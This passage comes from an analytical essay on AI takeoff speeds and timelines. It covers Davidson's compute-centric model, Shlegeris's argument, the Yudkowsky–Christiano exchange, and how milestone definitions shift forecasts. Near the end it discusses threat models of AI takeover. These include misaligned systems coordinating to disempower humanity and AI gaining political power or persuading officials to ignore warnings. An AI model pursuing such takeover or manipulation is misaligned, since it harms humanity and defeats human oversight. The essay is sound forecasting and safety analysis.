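The growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of the whole. Davidson first asked how long the takeoff would last if people only demonstrated these systems and never put them to work. Rising investment alone would increase the largest training run by about half a step a year, so four steps would take about eight years. A more careful simulation that included more of the delays and bottlenecks gave twelve years.

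Davidson then let AI do some of the research. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times what it was. It can rise further if AI workers far outnumber human ones, but the tasks that only people can do limit how far. His best guess for the upper limit was 1/(1 − x)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks would multiply output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating half would multiply it by between 2 and 8. The same reasoning applies to research, where higher output makes effective compute grow faster, which lets AI automate more tasks.

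In the model, investors and governments "wake up" and begin investing more heavily once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Growth in the human labour and physical capital used for hardware research then rises from about 4% a year to 17%, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

With all of this included, the takeoff in Davidson's best-guess scenario took about five years instead of twelve. Across his simulations, automation shortened takeoffs by a factor of about 2.5. Help from AI short of full automation also made full automation, the end of the takeoff, arrive about six years sooner than in an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast that left out this help.

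Davidson then varied the gap while keeping the requirement for full automation constant. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he reported that making the takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years. Each year off the takeoff therefore moves the end date back by a year and a half:

k = 3 / 2 = 1.5

and the slow takeoff gives more preparation only if w is above 2.5. Suppose, for example, that a five-year takeoff begins in ten years. The corresponding three-year takeoff begins in fifteen years and ends in eighteen. Preparation is 10 + 5w in the slow world and 15 + 3w in the fast one, and the two are equal at w = 2.5.

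This is roughly the result to expect from the six-step example, where the break-even value of w equals the speed-up from AI, since Davidson's speed-up was also about 2.5. The close agreement is partly luck, because in his model investment also changes pace and AI starts to help before it reaches the 20% mark.

His end milestone is full automation of cognitive work, which is not yet superintelligence. He thought that getting from there to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. If this last stretch takes the same time in both worlds, k is still 1.5 when we count to superintelligence. But the fast world reaches full automation three years later and might have more computing power by then. If that shortened the last stretch by six months, superintelligence would come two and a half years later than in the slow world, after a takeoff two and a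 half years shorter, and k would be only 1.

The trade-off made Davidson more confident that AGI would arrive by 2060. AGI could arrive by then even with a very high research requirement, because AI might become good enough to speed up research long before it met the requirement, and then help with the rest. He concluded that for AGI not to arrive by 2060, the requirement would probably have to be high and the gap narrow.

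### Doubts about the trade-off

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's report noted that readers would often run into the counterintuitive link between a narrow gap and a later arrival of AGI, and advised him to point it out wherever it came up. The link can confuse readers because Davidson labelled settings "aggressive" if they made takeoff faster and "conservative" if they made it slower, so an "aggressive" (narrow) gap delays AGI.

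The reviewer's main criticism was of the evidence for a four-step gap. Davidson had reasoned, for instance, that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five steps. The relation between brain size and IQ in people suggested two. The reviewer objected that the gap should be measured from the easiest useful task for AI to the hardest, and that differences within a single skill, or along a single scale such as IQ, are weak evidence of that distance. At best they put a lower limit on it, and averaging several lower limits makes no sense. If the reviewer is right and the gap is wider than four steps, the takeoff should be slower than Davidson thought and, for the same requirement, full automation should come sooner.

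A delay in putting AI to work doesn't necessarily change the trade-off. Davidson's model leaves out such delays, and the reviewer doubted that assuming a narrower gap could always make up for this. In the six-step example, suppose that AI begins to speed up research only a year after it becomes transformative. Superintelligence then arrives six months later than it would have without the delay in both worlds, after four and a half years in the slow one and five and a half in the fast one, so k is still 1. The trade-off weakens if the delay is so long that the fast takeoff is over before AI has begun to help, or if weaker systems take longer to put to use than stronger ones. Davidson expected weaker systems to have longer delays in general, but he thought delays would be short within AI research and chip production, where there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations.

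A more serious problem is that the two-for-three figure comes from changing the gap and holding everything else fixed. Whatever makes the gap wide may also limit how much AI can help. If the gap is wide because some research tasks stay hard to automate for a long time, those tasks would hold up the research, and AI might not double its pace. In the six-step example, the slow world has four steps left after its second year and must finish them in three years to tie with the fast world, which takes a pace of one and a third steps a year. If AI speeds up research by less than a third in the slow world while doubling its pace in the fast one, the slow world gets superintelligence later.

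Something similar can happen in Davidson's own model. With the requirement unchanged, widening the gap to seven steps can delay full automation if AI also becomes a poorer substitute for human researchers and can no longer make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. The mechanism still operates in such a case, but another effect outweighs it. His result is best read as an estimate of the gap's effect alone.

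The estimate also depends partly on how the model spaces out the easier tasks. In its code, each extra step between 20% and 100% automation lowers the compute needed for 5% automation by about 1.36 steps. So a wider gap brings forward the systems that first attract large investments by more than it brings forward the start of the takeoff. There is no obvious reason for the easier tasks to be further apart just because the harder ones are. If the spacing of the easier tasks stayed the same, large investments would start somewhat later in the slow world, and k would probably be smaller.

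### Faster growth in the inputs

Davidson's inputs to his model were soon out of date. A 2025 update used data from the research group Epoch AI to raise the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, slightly more than the one step a year of the running example. In the model's standard scenario, this moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update also assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. That implied a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, almost four steps below Davidson's 10^36. With both changes, the model put full automation in late 2028, and the average over more and less cautious settings was 2030.

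Faster growth in the inputs does not by itself change the break-even value of w. If everything in the six-step example happened twice as fast, the slow takeoff would end after two years and the fast one after two and a half. The fast takeoff would be six months shorter than the slow one and would end six months later. Both differences would be half as large as before, so k would still be 1.

The update cut the requirement for AGI by a factor of several thousand. Davidson had found that easier AGI also means a faster takeoff, so the updated forecast should have both an earlier end and a shorter takeoff than his original. This is consistent with his two-for-three result, which seems to show the reverse, because that result holds only for a fixed requirement.

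A new estimate of how much AI speeds up research could change the break-even value. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI able to automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Software is only part of effective compute. In the 2025 update, better algorithms contributed about a threefold gain each year and additional computing power about a fourfold one. If AI made software progress eight times faster and did not affect the supply of computing power, effective compute would grow about four times as fast as before, and w would have to be above 4 for a slow takeoff to be preferable. The threshold is about 1.4 at the low end of Forethought's range and about 15 at the high end. These thresholds apply to the start of the takeoff and would fall later, since Forethought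 expects progress to slow as software approaches its limits. The commenter who valued time during the takeoff at ten times ordinary time would still prefer a slow takeoff at the median estimate, but not at the high end.

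## Why a slow takeoff can cause earlier AI yet be evidence for later AI

If the amount of research needed to reach superintelligence is fixed, a slow takeoff usually brings it sooner, because AI can help with more of the research. Yet people who expect a slow takeoff tend to expect superintelligence later than people who expect a fast one. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who had once believed for the same reason that a slow takeoff implied shorter timelines, offered an explanation. Nobody knows how much research is needed. People see only what AI can do today, and how much further they think it has to go depends on the kind of takeoff they expect.

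In a slow takeoff, AI has large effects well before superintelligence. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can therefore point to something AI cannot yet do and conclude that superintelligence isn't close. In 2020, Shlegeris gave the examples of making a trillion dollars a year and being as competent as a bee. In a fast takeoff, AI might not make a trillion dollars a year until just before superintelligence, so the fact that it doesn't do so today is only weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

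He concluded that slow takeoffs cause shorter timelines but are evidence for longer ones. By "timelines" he meant the time until AGI, which is closer to E than to S. He thought the evidence outweighed the causal effect, so a good argument for a fast takeoff should make people expect AGI sooner.

Suppose a traveller is walking to a city and can rent a bicycle in the last village on the way. If the city is 30 kilometres away, she arrives sooner if the village is further from the city, because she cycles more of the route. But suppose she doesn't know how far away the city is and hasn't reached the village. If she hears that the village is 20 kilometres from the city, she knows she has more than 20 kilometres to go. If she hears that it is 2 kilometres from the city, she could be almost there.

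### An example with an unknown requirement

In the six-step example, superintelligence took six tenfold increases in effective compute. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to take 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps, and that transformative AI has not arrived yet. As before, developers complete one step a year before the takeoff and two a year during it. The difficulty gap is two steps in the fast world and four in the slow one.

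With a gap of two, even the smallest requirement, 3 steps, leaves one step to go before AI becomes transformative. The absence of transformative AI therefore doesn't rule out any of the requirements, and their average is 5.5 steps. With a gap of four, a requirement of 3 or 4 steps would mean that transformative AI was already here, so only 5, 6, 7 and 8 remain, and their average is 6.5.

| Research requirement | End date, fast takeoff (gap of 2) | End date, slow takeoff (gap of 4) |
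|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 2 years | ruled out |
| 4 steps | 3 years | ruled out |
| 5 steps | 4 years | 3 years |
| 6 steps | 5 years | 4 years |
| 7 steps | 6 years | 5 years |
| 8 steps | 7 years | 6 years |
| Average | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |

For any requirement that is possible in both worlds, the slow takeoff ends a year earlier than the fast one, because AI helps with two more steps. But the two rows with the earliest dates are impossible in the slow world. Excluding them raises the average requirement by one step and makes the average end date a year later, so this evidence for later AI exactly cancels the causal effect.

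On average, the slow takeoff starts after 2.5 years and lasts two, while the fast one starts after 3.5 years and lasts one. The average end date is the same, so the slow takeoff gives more preparation if w, the relative value of a year during the takeoff, is above 1. But the averages hide the chance of an early arrival, which matters to anyone afraid of being caught unprepared. The chance of superintelligence within two years is one in six in the fast world and zero in the slow one.

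The cancellation depends on how much AI speeds up development. If developers complete three steps a year during the takeoff, superintelligence arrives after 3.8 years on average in the slow world and 4.2 in the fast world. If they complete only one and a half, it arrives after 5.2 years on average in the slow world and 4.8 in the fast world. Widening the gap by one step raises the average requirement by half a step, which adds half a year at the old pace. It also lets AI help with one more step, which saves 1 − 1/m years, where m is the factor by which AI speeds up development. The added and saved time are equal when m is 2.

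What people know about the start date also matters. Suppose they know that transformative AI is exactly two steps away. Superintelligence then takes four steps and three years in the fast world, and six steps and four years in the slow one. No amount of help from AI can reverse this order, because the slow world has the same two steps before the takeoff and more steps during it. The order also holds once transformative AI has arrived, because the whole gap between transformative AI and superintelligence is still ahead in both worlds.

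Another assumption is that all six requirements are equally likely and that nothing above eight steps is possible. Suppose instead that there is no upper limit and each requirement is half as likely as the one before, so 3 steps has a probability of one half, 4 steps a quarter, 5 steps an eighth, and so on. Ruling out 3 and 4 leaves the same pattern shifted up by two steps. The average requirement is 4 steps in the fast world and 6 in the slow one, so transformative AI is on average two steps away in both. The fast takeoff ends after three years and the slow one after four.

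The fixed-start comparison is therefore better justified here than it was when the requirement was known, and it is the right one for someone whose uncertainty is open-ended in this way. But someone with independent reasons to think that superintelligence can't be very far off has less room to move the end date back, and should give more weight to AI's early help.

The absence of transformative AI today is also evidence about takeoff speed. If gaps of two and four steps seemed equally likely at the outset, and all six requirements were equally likely with either gap, then transformative AI would be absent today in every fast case and in two thirds of the slow ones. Its absence therefore raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 60%. If a forecaster also concludes that the requirement is only 3 or 4 steps, that probability rises to 100%.

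### Martin's reply

Sammy Martin's model of gradual self-improvement seemed to contradict Shlegeris, because smoother progress in the model led to earlier AGI. Martin replied that the model described different ways the world could be and left out what people know about it. He had set the level of intelligence that counts as AGI in advance and used it in every run. To represent Shlegeris's point, he suggested lowering that level in runs with a larger discontinuity, because people who expect a jump can believe that today's systems are already close to it.

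Martin thought Shlegeris was probably right that this would outweigh the benefit of early help. But he wasn't sure anyone could rigorously work out the size of the effect, and he noted that one could easily choose numbers to make the two cancel.

His equation shows how much the AGI level would have to change for the discontinuous takeoff to end first. With the values used earlier, intelligence starts at 0.5 and has to double three times to reach the AGI level of 4. The gradual takeoff reaches infinite intelligence after 1.76 units of time, and the discontinuous one after 2.30. If the jump comes after two doublings instead of three, the discontinuous takeoff ends after 1.79, almost the same as the gradual one. If it comes after one doubling, it ends after 1.39. Which takeoff ends first therefore depends on whether somebody who expects a jump also thinks AGI is at least one doubling closer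 than a gradualist does, which the equation can't determine.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano each hold fixed

Yudkowsky made a version of the same point in 2021, when he objected to Christiano that the correct graph has the slow curve peaking later than the fast one. Christiano never replied to this directly in the conversation that followed. He came closest near the end, when the two were discussing the system that finally ends the world. He said that if that system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom".

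That argument holds the difficulty of the technology fixed. If weaker systems can already do a slower version of the same thing, the decisive events happen earlier than they would if everything depended on one final ingredient. Yudkowsky's graph and that argument can both be right, because the graph starts instead from what people could see in 2021. AI had not transformed the world by then, so anyone who thinks it must do so gradually before superintelligence has to leave time for that.

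Christiano seems to accept the other half of the argument. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change "if all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano answered that if this meant something like a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to capture its energy), and not just that things felt crazy, his prediction would have been wrong and important assumptions behind it would have failed. A very early end date would therefore have been evidence against a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky conceded that if AI became so widespread that it produced 10% economic growth in a year, this would look like the beginning of Christiano's story, partly because timelines would have turned out to be that long.

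They still disagree about whether large effects have to come first. Christiano expects AI to become useful gradually in each field until its output is comparable to that of people. He thinks its impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. Once AI had doubled the pace of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement has a threshold, as a nuclear reactor does. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. A system just short of such a threshold might have little effect.

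Yudkowsky also doubts that even very capable AI would show up in economic statistics. He argued that a vaccine takes a day to design but years to get approved, so designing it in an hour would change little. The company that ends the world might have technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and that it was improbable that every country would refuse to build them. He added that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also be appearing out of nowhere.

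This affects how much we can infer from ordinary economic growth about when superintelligence will arrive. If Christiano is right, ordinary growth is good evidence that superintelligence is some years away, but if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, growth could stay ordinary until superintelligence arrives, so it is almost no evidence about the date. Yudkowsky's view doesn't imply an early date, and he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a pretty big deal ten years later and there were still no AGI.

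In the comments on the published exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for early evidence of which of them was right. Yudkowsky suggested that large increases in GDP would be an early sign of Christiano's world, and rapid success at proving theorems a sign of his own. Christiano put about 8% on AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky put at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which by those figures favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. The result is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because Christiano had said the medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

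### Giving up the early date or the slow takeoff

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo applied Christiano's test to a scenario in which human-level AI arrives in 2030 and world output doubles during 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must also have doubled over the four years from 2025 to 2028, which requires average growth of about 19% a year. If output grew by the usual 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years.

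Anyone who finds this implausible has to become more doubtful of human-level AI in 2030, the slow takeoff, or both. According to Kokotajlo, Cotra and Christiano mostly lowered their confidence in the early date, while he mostly lowered his in the slow takeoff, though all three did some of both. They responded differently because they started with different beliefs about the research requirement. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than Christiano did that six or fewer tenfold increases in computing power would be enough with the ideas of the time, and less likely that thirteen or more would be needed.

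In the example with the unknown requirement, Kokotajlo is like the forecaster who is confident that only 3 or 4 steps remain. On this view, a slow takeoff would already have begun, and it hasn't, so the takeoff will be fast. Christiano is more like someone who is confident of the four-step gap and rules out the two lowest requirements. They can agree completely on what AI has done so far.

### Timelines and takeoff in forecasts

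Davidson found that AGI's difficulty also links timelines to takeoff speed: if AGI is easier to develop, it arrives earlier and takeoff is faster. The difficulty gap is part of the research requirement, so a small requirement limits how wide the gap can be. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives odds under each of two estimates of how many operations it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. The higher estimate was his median. Both sets of odds assume that AGI arrives by 2100 and measure takeoff from 20% automation to full automation.

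| Length of takeoff | Probability if the median requirement is 10^36 | Probability if the median requirement is 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

At the other extreme, Davidson found it hard to get the model to produce a takeoff of more than ten years without a requirement of at least 10^38. His reasoning resembles Shlegeris's. AI had so little economic impact in 2023 that Davidson thought even the 20% mark was a long way off. A takeoff of more than ten years would mean that AGI was much harder to reach than the 20% mark, even with fast progress, so the total requirement would be very large.

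He gave more reasons for long timelines and slow takeoffs to go together. Some recent progress came from using a growing share of the world's chips for AI, which can't go on forever, and chips will become harder to improve as they approach physical limits. If AI becomes transformative only after a long time, developers may already have used up these sources of growth, which would make progress during the takeoff slower.

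The two-for-three trade-off still holds for any fixed requirement. But both the requirement and the gap vary across the futures Davidson considered possible, and futures with a small requirement tend to have early AGI and a fast takeoff.

Cotra made a related claim about the start date on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer timeline to fully automated science, leaving room for more acceleration before that milestone. In the example with equally likely requirements, the slow takeoff instead begins a year earlier on average. The example leaves out anything that slows research both before and after the start date, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas. If every step took twice as long in the slow world, S and D would both double.

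The AI Futures Project's progress checks allow a similar calculation. In 2026 the project judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as its scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. The scenario, published in spring 2025, put the superhuman coder about two years away and superintelligence roughly a year after that. If everything ran at 80% of that pace, the superhuman coder would take two and a half years to arrive and the takeoff from there to superintelligence would last fifteen months.

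But a shared cause can also make long timelines go with fast takeoffs. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short, because a long wait, for example due to a ban on large training runs, lets unused computing power build up. Long timelines will therefore tend to go with slow takeoffs if forecasters are mainly uncertain about how hard superintelligence is to build. If they are mainly uncertain about how long developers will hold back while chips accumulate, a later start could mean a faster takeoff.

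In simulations of the AI Futures Model, takeoff tended to be faster when AI arrived earlier. The model also shows that early help from AI with research causes full automation of coding to arrive sooner. When the AI Futures Project introduced the model in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous model's, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

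The group adjusted its takeoff forecasts beyond what the simulations gave because they thought the model left out reasons for a faster takeoff. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation took five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence, but his overall median was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. If nothing else changes, the correlation in the simulations suggests that he should also have become a little more confident in a fast takeoff. But the correction for retraining time later in the year made very fast takeoffs less likely even as timelines shortened. A correlation across simulations is a poor guide to updating on news that is mainly about the takeoff.

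Some forecasts estimate only one of the two quantities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, treats writing software and choosing good research directions as a single skill in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model can therefore estimate when AI will automate AI research, but not how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Model has a separate phase for that period, in which AI with superhuman research judgement speeds up its own development. METR notes that takeoff could be faster than its own model implies if such judgement makes research vastly more efficient.

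### Reading the usefulness of today's AI

Forecasters can now measure how much AI already helps, so they no longer have to rely only on the absence of large effects. The AI Futures Project thinks the best simple way to predict when AI will fully automate coding is to take the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtract one, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. As an invented example, suppose the remainder doubles every year and full automation comes when AI makes coding nine times as fast. If AI makes coding twice as fast today, the remainder is 1 and has to reach 8, which takes three years. If AI makes coding only 1.5 times as fast today, the remainder is 0.5 and reaching 8 takes four years.

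So less useful AI today means a later start date, as in Shlegeris's argument. But the rule assumes a particular relation between usefulness and distance. AI may be more useful than expected because the research requirement is smaller than people thought, so less work remains, or because AI becomes useful at a lower level of ability, which means a wider difficulty gap. Superintelligence comes sooner in either case, but a wider gap also means a longer takeoff.

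Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecast based on recent progress in software engineering, combines both explanations. Its author concludes that AI is further along than expected and more useful at a given level of ability, and expects faster progress over the coming year for both reasons.

The essay also shows how much a takeoff forecast depends on the kind of work considered. A common measure of AI ability is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, that length now seems to be about 20 times as great as on METR's standard set of tasks, though the author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, it is shorter than on METR's set. A forecaster could therefore conclude that the takeoff is about to begin or that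 it is still some way off, depending on whether they look only at the easily checked tasks or at the companies' daily work.

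## How the choice of milestones changes both quantities

In the slow takeoff of the running example, transformative AI arrives in two years and superintelligence in four. Suppose that next year a company releases a system that handles most office tasks about as well as a typical employee, and that many people call it AGI. Research and the economy carry on at roughly their old pace for another year, so the system isn't transformative in the sense used so far. A forecaster who uses this system as the milestone reports a timeline of one year and a takeoff of three years, while one who uses transformative AI reports two years for both.

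| Start milestone | Years until it arrives (S) | Years from there to superintelligence (D) | Total (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder AGI | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformative AI | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Two forecasters who expect the same events on the same dates can seem to disagree about when powerful AI arrives and how quickly it then improves, because they define "powerful AI" differently. Takeoff length is the time from the arrival of powerful AI to a later end milestone. If that end milestone stays fixed, an easier definition of powerful AI makes the timeline shorter and the takeoff longer by the same amount.

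People can also disagree while using the same words. Two people might both expect "AGI in two years and superintelligence two years later", but one uses "AGI" for the milder system and expects transformative AI a year after it, while the other uses "AGI" for transformative AI. The second person would describe the first person's forecast as a three-year timeline with a one-year takeoff.

The formula for preparation, P = S + w · D, gives misleading results if the start milestone changes but w doesn't. With w at 10, the stricter start gives 2 + 20 = 22 and the milder one gives 1 + 30 = 31, although the total time is the same. The difference arises because the milder start counts the second year as part of the takeoff, so the formula multiplies it by ten. If that year is worth no more than an ordinary one, the three years of the longer takeoff are worth (1 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 7 on average, and the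 total is 22 again. An estimate of w is therefore valid only for the start milestone it was based on.

### What today's AGI dates refer to

In a footnote to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra says that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it, which exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last. She also suspects that many people who don't worry much about extinction expect AGI very soon but don't expect AI to transform the physical world for a very long time. If so, they still disagree with more worried people about timelines, but about timelines to a milestone later than AGI.

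The earliest start date one could choose has already passed. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI has defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans and, in its charter, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Toby Walsh is confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*). Brockman had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

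If Brockman is right, S is zero and the takeoff began three months ago. Suppose he and a stricter forecaster both expect superintelligence at the start of 2031, but she expects AGI at the start of 2029. The takeoff then lasts a little over four years on his forecast and two years on hers.

Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has described two milestones that could each mark the start of takeoff. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50% chance that "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, would arrive by 2028. He expected "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, three to six years later. Superintelligence comes after both, so on his forecast a takeoff that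 starts at minimal AGI is three to six years longer than one that starts at full AGI.

In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the AI critic Marcus accused Legg of switching to a much easier definition of AGI than the one the two had discussed in public a year before. Legg had written that AGI wasn't far off, and that he meant AI that beats typical human performance on nearly all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. If Marcus is right, part of the apparent shortening of the timeline comes from the change in definition. *A Definition of AGI* uses a slightly higher standard than Legg's, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

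DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, uses a much stricter standard. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His test is whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

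From the headline dates, Legg seems to have the shorter timeline, since 2028 comes before 2029. But Hassabis's AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one. If minimal AGI arrives at the start of 2028, Legg's intervals put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, at least a year after Hassabis expects something similar. (Legg gave those intervals when 2028 was still about two years off, so he may have shortened them since.)

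Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved from "three to five years" in June 2026 to "two to three" in October, according to 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The middle of his range shifted from mid-2030 to spring 2029. If he meant the same thing by AGI both times, his timeline became more than a year shorter without a change of definition.

Some forecasts give an end milestone the name of a start milestone. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. He treats its arrival as the deadline for alignment, so it marks the end of the time to prepare. Subtracting Legg's 2028 from Ord's 2038 would give a ten-year takeoff that neither of them has predicted.

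### Economic tasks and AI research tasks

Davidson's 2023 estimates show how much the start milestone matters even when one person makes both forecasts. He usually measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he also gave odds for going from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development alone.

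| Length of takeoff | Probability, tasks in the whole economy | Probability, tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The median is about three years when measured by tasks across the economy and somewhere between three and ten when measured by tasks in AI research. Both figures reflect the same view of how AI would develop. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time it could do 20% of the economy's tasks, he thought it might already be doing 40% of those in AI research and speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.8. His more cautious guess was 20% of the research tasks and a factor of 1.3. The economic measure therefore starts when progress is already fast, while the research measure starts earlier and includes some slower years. AI research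 may also reach full automation sooner, but his odds imply that the starting point shifts by more than the endpoint.

The percentage of tasks AI can perform also depends on how much reorganisation one allows. The tasks in a job usually depend on one another, so giving a fifth of them to a machine means rearranging the rest, which can take decades. "Readily" in Davidson's definition allows only about a year. AI that can take over part of a job that quickly has to be nearly good enough to do all of it. If the definition allowed ten years instead, weaker AI would qualify, so the 20% mark would come earlier and the takeoff would be longer.

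The choice of which year's tasks to count also matters. Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating everything. AI could similarly reach 20% of the tasks of 2020 over several decades of what would feel like ordinary progress. Measuring takeoff from the 20% milestone would then include many years with little sign of takeoff.

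### Capability and impact

Davidson's percentages describe what AI could do if organisations made it a priority. He distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities improve around AGI, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI's effects on some part of the world grow. If developers manage to align AGI, so that it does what they intend, he weakly expects impact takeoff to be slower than capability takeoff. He roughly estimated three years from AI being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do all of them, and ten years from AI actually being used in 20% of tasks to being used in more than 95%.

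He gave three reasons for the longer figure. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to AI that seems safe. Few governments, for instance, would let AI run the country as soon as it could.

But impact can also grow faster than ability. An AI company might keep its best systems for its own research until progress slows, and then release superhuman AI all at once. That AI might get past the usual barriers quickly, for example by honestly persuading regulators that it could cure diseases. If AI isn't aligned, Davidson expects the takeoff in impact to be faster than the takeoff in ability. Human decisions limit what such AI does only until the systems realise that together they could disempower humanity.

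He estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy. Adding that much corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. The economic effect would stay that small only if AI's abilities improved very quickly or companies were very slow to use them.

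In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a statement announcing a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for slow impact while expecting AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the argument about bottlenecks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

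In effect, they count from the arrival of an ability to the point when hospitals, firms and governments have changed how they work, but they don't date either point. One could therefore accept both Hassabis's date for AGI and their account of what follows. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in June 2026 that AI would bring a century of change in ten years. If that decade begins when he expects AGI to arrive, the effects of AGI will still be spreading in the late 2030s.

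Hospitals and ministries can do little to delay research inside an AI company, and Davidson thought capability and impact would stay close together there. Kapoor and his co-authors doubt a rapid takeoff in AI research for a separate reason. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In one of their evaluations, frontier agents wrote papers on AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. This evidence concerns capability, so better models could overturn it even if clinical trials still took as long as they do now.

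### World output and the point of no return

Christiano's doubling test measures impact, since it is based on how fast world output grows. Even on a single growth curve, the date depends on the milestone. The median projection in economist David Roodman's extrapolation of world output reaches infinity in 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that on this curve AI would be transformative by about 2037, if "transformative" means able to make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

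Kokotajlo thinks world output is a poor measure of both timelines and takeoff. He argues that people who want to prepare should care about the point of no return, the date after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. It could be the day a dangerous system goes into use, the day its training ends, or a time years earlier when weaker systems have already set events on a bad course.

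Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, each after some delay. For growth to be a good guide, the abilities behind the two would have to arrive together and the delays would have to be about the same length. Kokotajlo sees several ways for the point of no return to come first:

- A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth having as the power behind a political faction, but speeding up the whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than workers.
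- New products need testing and factories, whereas political and military takeovers can be quick. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- A dangerous AI might not have to defeat anybody, if it could persuade the people in charge to go on ignoring those who warn about it.
- AI built for persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on how to make AI safe.

He also points to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850.

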